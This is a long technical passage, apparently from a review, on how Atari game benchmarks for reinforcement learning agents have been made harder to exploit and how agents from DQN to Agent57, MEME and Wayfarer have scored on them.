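Machado and colleagues wanted to make replay unreliable without making the games noticeably harder for an agent that watches the screen. Their solution, sticky actions, works at every frame:

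- Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς
- Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

Here aₜ is the action the agent has chosen, Aₜ is the action the game actually receives, and ς is the stickiness, set to 0.25. A new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds, which hardly matters to a player who can see the result and correct for it.

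Random delays matter a great deal to the Brute because it relies on repeating a recorded list of actions exactly. Each time the list switches to a different action, the switch has a 25% chance of being delayed, so a list with only 20 switches has a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of running as recorded. Once a delay changes the screen, the Brute is in a history it has never recorded. Every action there has the same value, minus infinity, so it has to choose at random.

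Machado and colleagues then trained all the agents again with sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders, while DQN lost 11% on Asterix and gained 2% on Space Invaders. DQN did worse than in earlier published results on only three of 60 games (Breakout, Gopher and Pong). It evidently had not been relying on exact repetition, even though the deterministic games allowed it.

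These results do not measure how well the best blind player could do with sticky actions. The Brute fails partly because it treats every new history as unrelated to earlier ones, and a fixed list of moves chosen to tolerate small delays might do much better. Properly measuring how much perception adds to the score would require searching for the best such list and comparing its score with DQN's.

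Researchers had already tried several other ways to discourage memorisation. The table draws on the comparison by Machado and colleagues.

| Method | What varies | What remains exploitable, or goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial no-ops | The agent does nothing for a random number of steps at the start | Everything after the start is still deterministic |
| Human starts | The game begins from one of several positions in a human's game | Everything after the start is still deterministic |
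| Random action noise | A random action sometimes replaces the chosen one | Replay fails, but so may a careful player at a dangerous moment |
| Random frame skips | Each action lasts for a random number of frames | The agent still has perfect reaction time, because every action starts immediately |

With the usual limit of 30 no-ops, a game has at most 31 openings, and a program like the Brute can learn a separate sequence of actions for each. In Freeway, the no-ops have no effect. Human starts produce more varied situations, but the scores are hard to compare, since an agent that takes over a game of Pong halfway through cannot win 21 points. Both methods also let an agent exploit bugs that require a perfectly timed sequence of actions, as in Q*bert.

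The way randomness is added also matters in Q*bert, because a single wrong hop can send the player off the edge. Replacing actions at random can therefore make an agent lose a life even when it plays well. With sticky actions, an agent near the edge can stop pressing in time, and the unwanted hop will probably not continue, whereas a fixed random delay would continue the old action whatever the agent did.

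Machado and colleagues also reproduce an experiment on 61 games with two versions of an agent called HyperNEAT, one that learned by memorising and one that trained with random disturbances. The memorising version scored higher when the games were deterministic and much lower when they were not, so a deterministic benchmark would have ranked the less robust version first.

### Blank screens and the need for memory

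Hausknecht and Stone could not identify a partially observed game among DQN's 49 when the agent had four screens, so they made one. Flickering Pong runs as usual, but at each step the agent receives a blank screen with probability ½. The agent needs at least two visible screens to work out where the ball is heading. A stack of four has fewer than two visible screens 31% of the time, compared with about 1% for a stack of ten.

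They also built a recurrent agent, DRQN, by replacing one of DQN's layers with an LSTM. DRQN sees one screen at a time and trains on sequences of ten. It averaged 12.1 points on Flickering Pong, compared with −9.9 for DQN. Some units in the LSTM responded to events that no single screen reveals, such as the ball bouncing off a paddle, so the network was combining information over time. When Hausknecht and Stone reduced the flicker after training, DRQN's score rose, and it was nearly perfect when every screen was visible.

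Hausknecht and Stone describe a DQN with ten stacked screens, which has the same amount of history as DRQN, but they do not specify whether the score of −9.9 belongs to that version or to one with the usual four. The score is weaker evidence about memory if DQN had ten screens, because it would then nearly always have had the information it needed and failed to learn how to use it. With four screens, it would often have lacked that information.

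Pong was the only one of the ten flickering games where the recurrent agent did significantly better than the non-recurrent one. On Beam Rider, a space shooter, it did significantly worse, scoring 618 points against the non-recurrent agent's 1,686. The differences on the other eight games were not significant. A plausible reason recurrence rarely helped is that missing a screen does little harm in many games, because the next visible one arrives a fraction of a second later and shows nearly everything again.

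On nine games without flicker, the recurrent agent again had no systematic advantage over DQN. It scored much higher on Frostbite (2,875 to 519) but much lower on Beam Rider (3,269 to 6,923). On Ms. Pac-Man it scored 2,048 to DQN's 2,363, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The recurrent agent probably beat DQN on Frostbite because its network happened to find a good policy and DQN's did not, rather than because it had memory. In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo and then enters it to reach the next level. After about 12,000 games, the recurrent agent learned to finish the first level reliably, and its score jumped. DQN had the information it needed to do the same, since the four screens it sees show how the floes are moving. When Hausknecht and Stone made Frostbite flicker, which should have made memory more valuable, the recurrent agent lost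 its advantage, scoring 414 against DQN's 436.

### Is Atari partially observed?

These experiments help answer a question from early work on ALE. Bellemare and colleagues noted that exactly predicting the paddle in Pong requires the last 18 actions, far more history than DQN receives. If that information is valuable, an agent with a record of its own actions should play better than one without.

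Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, tested an agent of this kind for a different reason. To update its beliefs about a hidden state, an agent needs to know what it just did as well as what it sees. DRQN receives only screens, so they paired each screen with the preceding action and passed the pairs to the LSTM.

On ordinary Pong, the agent with a record of its actions averaged 18.5 and DRQN averaged 18.3. On Flickering Pong, they averaged 7.0 and 1.6. The largest difference was on flickering Frostbite, where they scored 2,002.5 and 673.5. On ordinary Frostbite, the agent with the record scored slightly less than DRQN. Past actions therefore helped when the screen was often blank but made little difference otherwise. A player who can see the paddle can correct its position without predicting it, even if the 18 actions may well be necessary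 to predict it exactly.

The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. Hausknecht and Stone reported a score of 12.1 for DRQN on Flickering Pong, but Zhu and colleagues got 1.6 with an agent of the same design. That difference is larger than the one between the two agents Zhu and colleagues were comparing.

Some Atari games flicker even when unmodified. The console could draw only so many objects at once, so programmers often showed an object on every other frame and relied on the slow fading of 1970s television screens to hide the gaps. Most agents remove the flicker by merging successive frames, which Machado and colleagues describe as removing the most benign form of partial observability. Zhu and colleagues still count Asteroids as partially observed, because parts of its picture vanish for several frames in a row. Hausknecht and Stone had chosen Asteroids for the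 same reason, thinking recurrence might help, but their recurrent agent scored 1,020 to DQN's 1,070.

Atari is, strictly speaking, partially observed, but in the games these researchers tested, the information missing from four screens would have added few points to the scores of the agents of the time. The researchers tested about ten games out of several dozen, and none of the agents was good at the hardest ones, so the tests would not have revealed a need for memory late in a long game. Results from R2D2, a much stronger recurrent agent from 2019, later reopened the question of whether memory helps in Atari.

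### Hiding parts of the screen

Barsainyan and colleagues hid particular things instead of whole screens. STORI, their set of altered games, covers Breakout, Boxing, Gopher and Bank Heist. They trained two agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, from scratch on each version. Both agents learn a model of the game, but STORM uses a transformer to do it. Training lasted 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, and they repeated it three times.

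In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break blocks. When the ball was visible only in a band between the blocks and the paddle, DreamerV3's average fell from 60.7 to 10.7 and STORM's from 24.2 to 12.1. When the agents saw only a random circle of the screen at each step, as if by torchlight, the averages were 1.9 and 4.0. In Gopher, hiding the animal's tunnels cut DreamerV3's score by about half and STORM's by three quarters. (DreamerV3's three runs on ordinary Breakout varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 41.9, so the exact size of its drop means little.)

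We can't tell from these experiments how many of the lost points a better memory could have recovered. Both agents already have some form of memory, and Barsainyan and colleagues did not train a memoryless agent for comparison. They also did not train one with a perfect record of everything visible so far, a comparison that Tao and colleagues made in Battleship. In the torchlit version, the ball may be out of sight for so long that no memory would help much.

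Some agents found ways around the change. In Bank Heist, the player drives around a town robbing banks, and Barsainyan and colleagues hid the city blocks in 75% of frames. STORM's average score fell from 1,016 to 43, but DreamerV3's rose from 562 to 850. DreamerV3 had learned to stay near the city gates, rob the banks close by and leave for the next city, so it rarely needed to know where the blocks were. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that it remembered the streets better than STORM.

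Changing a game can also introduce a loophole. In one version of Gopher, the player's attempts to fill holes sometimes failed and earned no points. DreamerV3 averaged 11,334 on this version, more than three times its normal score, though its scores varied enormously between runs. Barsainyan and colleagues attribute this to an edge case in how their code cancelled rewards.

### Changing the rules and the graphics

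In all these experiments the agents trained on the altered games, except in a few tests of trained agents at different levels of flicker. Testing an agent on a version it did not train on instead measures what it learned from the original.

The simplest way to get new versions of a game is to use the console's own switches, which changed the mode and difficulty of many games. Machado and colleagues added these settings to ALE. Freeway, for example, has eight single-player modes. The original designers made these modes, so they are free of experimenter bias. However, many of them are harder, so a lower score may only reflect the added difficulty.

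Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore concentrated on changes that make a game easier or should make no difference. Their software, HackAtari, alters a game by overwriting values in the console's memory while it runs, and has more than 224 variations across 33 games. The agents had trained on the unmodified games for 200 million frames, with a sticky-action probability of 0.25.

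In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. In the altered version, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This makes the opponent weaker and leaves the ball's movement unchanged, so a player who watches the ball should do at least as well as before.

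The table gives scores for DQN, PPO and IMPALA on the original and the altered game. PPO, a widely used method, adjusts the policy directly. IMPALA learns from many copies of a game at once and here uses a larger network. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, which reduces the effect of unusual games.

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
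| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: all blocks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields one pixel to the right | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |

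DQN went from winning almost every point in Pong to losing most of them. Both DQN and PPO had been using the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was. Earlier work that Blüml and colleagues cite had found the same shortcut and shown that it is easy to miss. Heat maps of what PPO attended to in Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent appeared to be playing sensibly.

Judging by the score gap, ordinary Pong barely rewards tracking the ball, since a player can do nearly as well by tracking the opponent. The change also reversed the agents' ranking. DQN beat IMPALA by ten points on the original game but lost by 21 on the altered one, so the original score did not indicate which agent was better at following the ball.

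The drops in score have different explanations. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey at the top of the screen, and she can also score by collecting fruit or punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys removes a source of points, so some loss was inevitable. But PPO and IMPALA scored nothing, so they did not collect fruit or reach the joey even with no monkeys in their way. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to fight monkeys, which earned many points in the original game, but had never learned to rescue the joey.

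In Boxing, a person whose boxer changes colour can press a direction, see which figure moves and carry on. The agents could not learn during the test, and most of them saw only four screens at a time. Their failure may therefore reflect an inability to adapt during a game as much as a poor understanding of boxing. Ordinary Boxing never rewarded adapting in this way, because the colours were always the same.

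Blüml and colleagues checked their claim that the changes were easy by testing about 130 people on 15 games, each with one variation. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. Average scores rose on 13 games and fell on two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Everyone played the altered version last, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but it can't explain the contrast with the agents. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from pixels, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

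Agents that received a list of objects and positions instead of pixels coped well with new colours. Most changes to the rules still greatly reduced their performance, so poor vision cannot be the whole problem.

HackAtari can change only what the game keeps in its working memory. For instance, it can stop the monkeys in Kangaroo from appearing, but it cannot move the ladders. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so a researcher can edit any rule, picture or reward in the code. It also runs fast enough to train a PPO agent for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor.

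Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on 15 of the rewritten games and tested it on altered versions. It scored lower on most of these versions, including simplified ones, and in several games changing only the graphics was enough to cause a drop. Scores also fell in the HackAtari study, where agents had trained with sticky actions, which Delfosse and colleagues did not use. Sticky actions prevent an agent from replaying a fixed list of moves, but they don't prevent it from relying on the wrong object, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong.

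There are two reasons for caution about the JAXtari results. First, the rewritten games are close copies that still differ slightly from the originals in timing or collisions. Delfosse and colleagues say that such differences are enough to stop a trained agent from transferring directly between the copy and the original, which is a sign of how narrow the agents' skills are. Second, they acknowledge that some edits change a game's aim or best strategy. If an edit turns a bonus into a penalty, a low score from an agent that keeps collecting it is not evidence of a shortcut, because the agent is doing what it learned to do.

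The agents may have been able to learn to track the ball, but the game they trained on did not require it. If a researcher trained them on a mixture of ordinary Pong and the version with the lazy opponent, the shortcut would no longer be enough to score well, and agents that tracked the ball would outscore those that did not. Such training would take little compute in JAXtari, but Delfosse and colleagues have so far used the edits only for testing.

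### What editing cannot add

Altered Atari games are still two-dimensional and usually show the whole playing field on one screen. The closest thing to a navigation test in HackAtari is Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze, where DQN's score fell from 4,232 to 602 and PPO's from 7,225 to 357. The agents had learned to play one maze, not mazes in general. But the whole new maze was visible from the start, so the test doesn't measure whether agents can find their way to places they can't see.

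The demands on memory are also small. In a flickering game, the chance that the next ten screens are all blank is 1 in 1,024, and ten screens last about two thirds of a second. An agent can therefore do well by remembering the last moment or so. It never has to recall something from several minutes ago, as a person does when they find a key and go back to a locked door they passed earlier.

The agent also doesn't control what it sees. In the torchlit version of Breakout, the circle of light falls at random, so the agent cannot point it at the ball. A person in a dark room chooses where to shine the torch, and deciding where to look is a large part of finding one's way. Researchers could program a view that follows the player and turns when the player turns, but they would then be designing a new game around the ability they wanted to test, and would lose the independence that made commercial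 games attractive.

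## The record of Atari scores from 2013 to 2026

The editing experiments cover only part of the suite and a handful of agents. For everything else, the best evidence is the scores researchers have published on the unmodified games since 2013. If one kind of agent keeps failing a game and agents with some added ability pass it, the game probably requires that ability. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because two published agents usually differ in several ways.

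### The first baselines

Bellemare and colleagues published scores for 55 games along with ALE. Their learning agents used SARSA(λ), a close relative of Q-learning, and worked from hand-designed descriptions of the screen or the console's memory. Each agent learned from 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more for its score.

Three trivial policies that ignored the screen served as baselines for testing whether learning improved scores. One acted at random, one repeated a single action for the whole game, and one repeated a single action 95% of the time and acted at random otherwise. On 40 of the 55 games, a learning agent beat all three. In Tennis and Double Dunk, the best policy was to do nothing, because an agent that doesn't play can't lose points.

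Two search programs used ALE's save-and-restore function to try moves before choosing one. Breadth-first search tried every sequence of actions and could look only about a third of a second ahead. UCT, which mostly explores the most promising lines of play, looked up to five seconds ahead. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to collect swimmers and surface before its air runs out, breadth-first search scored 288, the best learner 665 and UCT 5,132. On 49 games, at least one of the search programs beat both the learners and the trivial policies.

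Four of the six exceptions were games with sparse rewards:

| Game | Random play | Best policy holding one action | Best learner | Best search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.0 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Private Eye | −754 | 1,947 | 684 | 100 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| Venture | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.0 | 0.0 |

The search programs had a perfect model of each game and still scored almost nothing. A search can only prefer one line of play to another if it finds a reward on one of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer has to climb ladders, use a rope and avoid a skull to reach a key. This takes about 70 decisions, and reaching the first important item in Private Eye, a gun, takes about 600, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026).

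In Freeway, a chicken scores by crossing the road. Random moves almost never get it across, so search found no moves that scored better than others. But holding the joystick up scored 21.0, and adding a few random actions raised this to 22.5. The reference human scored 29.6, according to the list in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). A blind policy, which ignores the traffic, therefore gets about three quarters of the human score in Freeway, whereas the best blind policy in Private Eye gets less than 3%.

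Montezuma's Revenge seemed to Bellemare and colleagues to require high-level planning far beyond their methods. Later scores suggest that exploration was the bigger obstacle.

### What an average hides

The human-normalised score puts every game on a common scale, with random play at 0% and the reference human at 100%. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human 30.5, so PPO's 391 points in the HackAtari tests come to 100 × (391 − 1.7)/(30.5 − 1.7), or about 1,350%. In Private Eye, where the human scored 69,571, the same 391 points would come to about 0.5%.

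Researchers then have to combine the games into one number. Consider two agents on eight games:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-normalised scores, % | 110, 120, 130, 140, 160, 180, 200, 300 | 0, 0, 130, 140, 160, 180, 900, 2,490 |
| Mean | 167.5 | 500 |
| Median | 150 | 150 |
| Interquartile mean | 152.5 | 152.5 |
| Capped mean | 100 | 75 |

Agent B fails two games completely, but the medians are equal and B's mean is three times as high. The interquartile mean, which many recent papers use, averages only the middle half of the results. Extremely high scores therefore don't distort it, but here it also leaves out the two games that B failed. The capped mean counts any score above 100% as 100% and any score below 0% as 0%. B's failures lower it, but it is the same for all agents that beat the human reference on every game.

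If the two games B failed were the only ones that required exploration, an agent that could not explore at all would win on the mean and tie on the median. Something close to this happened with MuZero, an agent that learns a model of each game and searches it. MuZero did no better than random play on Venture, but *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives its score on Beam Rider as 27,469%, which by itself adds 482 percentage points to a 57-game mean.

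### How Agent57 passed the human reference on every game

By 2020, the strongest agents beat the reference human on just over 50 of the 57 games then in common use. On the rest, they often failed to learn at all, and different agents failed on different games. Never Give Up, an agent built for exploration, did well on several of the hardest games but scored about the same as a random player on Surround, where R2D2 had achieved the best possible score.

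Agent57 extends Never Give Up and was the first agent to beat the reference human on all 57 games. Its main addition is a way to adjust, for each game, how much it explores and how far ahead it values rewards.

The agent gives itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. At step t, the bonus is

rᵢ(t) = r_episodic(t) × min{max{α(t), 1}, 5}.

The first factor, r_episodic, is large when the current screen differs from those in a memory the agent builds up during the episode. The second factor, α, measures novelty over all of training and declines slowly as the agent sees more of the game. The limits of 1 and 5 mean that long-term novelty can raise the bonus up to fivefold but cannot reduce it. An agent that enters a room it has visited in thousands of earlier games, but not yet in the current one, still receives the episodic bonus, so it has a reason to pass through familiar rooms on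 the way to new ones.

Agent57 learns 32 policies at once. Policy number j maximises the game's reward plus a weighted bonus,

r(t) = rₑ(t) + βⱼ rᵢ(t),

with its own discount factor γⱼ. Here rₑ is the reward from the game, and βⱼ sets how much the policy cares about novelty. A policy with β at zero only wants points. The discount factors range from 0.99 to 0.9999, which extends the rough horizon from about a hundred steps to about ten thousand, or 11 minutes of play. The exploratory policies have the shorter horizons.

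One network for both kinds of reward proved unstable, so Agent57 estimates them with two and adds the results:

Q = Qₑ + βⱼ Qᵢ.

To test why separate networks for points and novelty help, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues used a room of 15 by 15 squares, empty except for one coin that ends the episode when collected. An agent scores best by walking straight to the coin, but it gets the largest novelty bonus by avoiding the coin and visiting every other square. As the bonus grew, a single network increasingly failed to learn to go straight to the coin, while separate networks did much better. The Atari game Surround presents a similar conflict, because trapping the opponent earns a point but sends the player back to the start. With separate networks, the agent's score in Surround rose from the level of random play to nearly optimal.

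The last part is a bandit algorithm, named after the gambler's slot machines, which decides which policy plays next:

1. At the start of each episode, it usually picks the policy with the highest combination of recent average score and an allowance for having seldom been tried.
2. The policy plays the whole episode.
3. The algorithm records the game score, without the novelty bonus or any discounting.
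4. It considers only the last 160 episodes, because the policies keep changing as they learn.

During training, it also picks a policy at random half the time, so every policy stays in use. An exploratory policy keeps a large share of the play only if its exploration leads to points.

The bandit's choices reveal differences between games that an average over the suite would hide. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tracked which policy scored best during training. In Skiing, a policy with a long horizon soon did best, while in H.E.R.O. one with a large bonus and a short horizon did best throughout. In Gravitar and Crazy Climber, exploratory policies did best early on and policies with longer horizons did best later.

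### Skiing and Montezuma's Revenge

Agent57 beat the human reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye took longer. Skiing took the longest, at 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play.

In Skiing, the player skis downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible. Each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the game gives its only reward at the end. Suppose the agent misses a gate 40 seconds before the finish, which is 600 steps at 15 decisions a second. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty has a weight of 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 0.0024, so the five seconds count as about a hundredth of a second. With γ at 0.9999, the weight is 0.94 and the penalty counts as 4.7 seconds.

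Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that R2D2 also beat the human baseline on Skiing when they raised its discount factor to 0.9999, so the longer horizon was enough without a novelty bonus. Using the same value on every game made R2D2 unstable and lowered its final performance, so Agent57 has to choose the horizon for each game.

Skiing also shows how uneven the human-normalized scale is. Random play scores −17,098, the reference human −4,337 and a perfect player −3,272. Perfect play therefore reaches only 108% on this scale, so playing Skiing well can't raise an agent's average much.

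In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that explores through occasional random actions rarely reaches the key, which gives the first reward, so its learning algorithm has nothing to learn from. A novelty bonus provides the intermediate signs of progress that the game's scoring leaves out. MuZero has a strong search but did poorly on this game and on Pitfall!, while Agent57 passed the human reference on both without searching a model. Planning with a model was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a human-level score on these games.

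Skiing and Montezuma's Revenge both mainly test the learning algorithm. In Skiing, once a good run is known, a policy can follow it by steering towards gates on the screen. Montezuma's Revenge has many rooms and shows the player only one at a time, but the rooms and the starting point never change. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent could find its way around an unfamiliar building.

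The record is less clear about memory. Agent57 is a recurrent agent, and its exploration bonus depends on remembering what it has seen in the episode, but it also explores far better than most earlier agents. We can't determine from its scores whether memory or exploration mattered once the agent had learned a good route.

### Fewer frames, and the use of saved states

Agent57 needed 41 years of play to learn Skiing, which is hard to describe as human-level in any ordinary sense. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEME, an agent that beat the reference human on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. MEME keeps Agent57's family of policies but trains all of them on each piece of experience, rather than only the policy that collected it. It also uses new value estimates sooner, with a safeguard that ignores updates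 when the estimates have already moved too far. The reduction in play compared with Agent57 ranged from ninefold on Road Runner to 721-fold on Skiing.

| | Agent57 | MuZero | MEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per game | 90 billion | 20 billion | 1 billion |
| Games above human reference | 57 | 51 | 57 |
| Mean | 4,766% | 4,998% | 4,087% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,041% | 1,185% |
| 5th percentile | 116% | 0% | 119% |

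MuZero has the highest mean and median, but it is the only one of the three agents that fails any games. MEME has the lowest mean and median but the highest score at the 5th percentile. Ranking the agents by their ability to handle whatever a game requires would give almost the opposite order from ranking them by their averages.

"General" here means that Kapturowski and colleagues used the same settings for every game, though they trained a separate network for each. They chose those settings using eight games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Skiing, Solaris and Surround, so the results on those eight do not show how the method performs on unseen games, which is what Bellemare and colleagues had proposed testing.

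Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber announced in 2018, used a different method to get high scores on Montezuma's Revenge. In its first form, it kept an archive of the situations it had reached, each with a saved copy of the game's state. It would pick a promising situation, restore the saved state, explore from there and add anything new to the archive. This let it explore beyond a distant room without having to survive the whole journey back each time, as an ordinary agent must. A later stage trained a policy that could play from the start without restoring saved states.

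Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, objected that Go-Explore had removed randomness during training. They argued that agents should train and be tested under the same conditions, because randomness can't be removed from realistic tasks. Restoring saved emulator states is a sensible way to design a good route through a known game, but a score obtained this way is weaker evidence that an agent can explore, since the emulator returns the agent to states it would otherwise have to reach itself. Hosu and Rebedea's experiments with human checkpoints had the same limitation.

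A version from 2021 reached human-level performance across the suite. It recognised situations from a shrunken picture of the screen, a method that Kapturowski and colleagues note is highly specific to Atari. The method works because a small picture of a room in Montezuma's Revenge is usually enough to tell which room it is and where the explorer stands.

### How good is the reference human?

All these results are measured against one games tester's scores. Toromanoff and colleagues instead compared agents with human world records, which they found for 58 of 61 games. On the tester-based scale, the median world record is about 4,400%, so an agent can score far above "human level" and still be far below the best human.

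Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN, had a median score of about 200% on the usual scale, where 100% is a human tester's score. Using the same formula with the human record as 100%, and under stricter training rules, its median was 2.8%. An improved version called Rainbow-IQN reached 3.1% and beat the record on four games.

The time limit also affects how many world records an agent beats. Rainbow-IQN beat none when episodes stopped after five minutes, one when they stopped after 30 minutes, and four when there was no limit. In games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score grows with time. World records also come from people who have played for hours, so stamina accounts for part of the gap between them and the tester. Records are useful for judging whether an agent is superhuman, but they make a poor zero-to-100 scale for skill.

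Toromanoff and colleagues also looked at why the agents fell short, and several of their reasons have little to do with memory or planning. In Bowling, a perfect game ends in one reward of 300, but training cuts every reward to at most 1. The agent therefore learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. In Bank Heist, the agent found that a bonus reappeared when it changed level, and spent the rest of the game collecting it. In River Raid, shooting a fuel tank earns points at once, while flying over it refuels the plane and allows a longer game. People understand what fuel is for, but the agents shot the tanks and died early.

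Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accept that the tester may underestimate what humans can do, and treat the tester's score as a standard of reasonable performance on each game. It works well enough for this purpose, because an agent that scores 0% on Venture has clearly failed to learn something, however skilled the tester was. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) proposes calling an agent "superhuman" only if it reaches a higher final score than people and learns faster than they do.

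### Scores in 2026

Recent research has mostly been about how much an agent can learn from limited experience. The Atari 100K benchmark allows 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, on each of 26 games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) combines five copies of BBF, an efficient agent from 2023, by averaging their value estimates. The combined agent had an interquartile mean score of 96% of the human reference, compared with 84% for a single BBF and 72% for a single network about as large as the five copies together. The paper does not compare the combined agent with the leading agents that learn a model of the game, so 96% may not be the record.

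Feigenbaum and colleagues describe the 26 games as not requiring advanced exploration or memory, which is mostly fair. But the list includes Freeway and Private Eye, two of the games on which search methods had done poorly in 2013. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports average Freeway scores for five agents after 100,000 steps, ranging from 0, for DreamerV3, to 21. Bellemare and colleagues had scored 21 in 2013 by holding the joystick up. The interquartile mean gives little weight to failures on such games, so an agent can approach human level on the benchmark without solving them. Kapturowski and colleagues had warned that a tight limit on training steps encourages researchers to concentrate on games where exploration is easier.

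The harder Atari games are still difficult for agents under stricter conditions. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, learns from a single copy of the game, with sticky actions, all 18 joystick inputs and no signal when it loses a life. They tested it with 200 million frames per game on the "challenging set", ten games that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues chose for their difficult exploration or delayed credit.

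Wayfarer learns its own multi-step skills. It first looks for screen features that depend on its actions and change slowly as it plays, since a slow change often means the agent has moved to a hard-to-reach part of the game. For each feature, it learns one skill that increases the value and another that decreases it. It can then choose a skill as if it were a single action. In Montezuma's Revenge, this reduces the number of decisions on the way to the key from 70 to a handful. In Private Eye, one skill reached the gun after 6% of training.

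Wayfarer's median was 69% of the human reference, well above Rainbow and close to DreamerV3. In an earlier comparison at 100 million frames, its median was 2.5 times that of a version without skills. A version that used skills only for exploration did about as well as Wayfarer on the hardest exploration games but worse overall, which suggests the skills also helped with credit assignment. On Pitfall!, no agent in the comparison scored above zero.

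These results are consistent with MEME's, because how hard Atari is still depends a great deal on the conditions. With the same 200 million frames per game, MEME beat the human on 54 of 57 games, so it must have done so on at least seven of these ten. But it learned from many copies of each game at once and was tuned on games that included five of these ten.

Wayfarer sees only stacked frames, and Lintunen and Machado list better memory among the things they would like to add. It nevertheless outscored the other agents they tested on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. This is limited evidence that better exploration can yield many more points in these games before memory becomes the main obstacle. The human scored higher than Wayfarer on both games, and nobody knows how much of that difference better memory would close.

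### Is Atari used up?

Researchers who want to show that a new idea works have good reason to use a benchmark other than Atari. Since 2020, agents have beaten the human reference score on every game, and on many games they can do so with two hours of practice. Further gains are small, hard to obtain and often the result of better tuning.

Castro thinks researchers should use ALE to understand how learning algorithms behave, though he agrees that it may no longer be useful if the only aim is to play Atari games well. He considers a familiar suite valuable because reviewers can tell when a score is surprising and compare it with earlier results. He recommends reading results game by game and asking which games improved, what they have in common and whether the same games improved in earlier studies.

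His own comparison of DQN and Rainbow supports this advice, since the ranking of the two agents changed dramatically depending on which games he averaged over. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) finds something similar in the scores of eight players from the Agent57 paper, including a human and a random player. On 15 of the 57 games, at least eight of the 28 pairs of players were in the opposite order from the consensus ranking. Some of this may be noise, but we would also expect it if different games rewarded different abilities.

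Castro's reply works best for exploration and delayed credit. A researcher with a new exploration method can look at Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Pitfall!, where years of results show what ordinary methods can and can't do, and largely ignore Pong. A researcher with a new memory method has no equally good list of games, and reading the scores one game at a time cannot help if no game clearly separates agents that remember from agents that don't.

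## Why researchers built first-person 3D worlds

Atari has no good list of memory tests, and few of its games require an agent to navigate. Bellemare and colleagues expected researchers to outgrow it. They suggested that once agents could play Atari games well, researchers should move on to the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, then to Nintendo's machines, and so on up to current consoles. Each has hundreds of commercial games, which become more realistic with each generation. The tests would get harder but still come from independent designers.

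In 2016, three groups released software platforms for building many environments, rather than a fixed set of games. Poznan University of Technology released ViZDoom, Microsoft released Project Malmo, and DeepMind released DeepMind Lab. Each platform uses a commercial 3D game but lets researchers write their own tasks.

### The case for 3D

Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016), in *ViZDoom*, objected that Atari games are two-dimensional, look little like the real world, and show the scene from outside, whereas a mobile robot sees it from its own position. They also noted that the best agents already outscored humans on average. Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016), in *DeepMind Lab*, wanted a platform that would also test navigation, planning and exploration in large worlds that the agent sees only in part.

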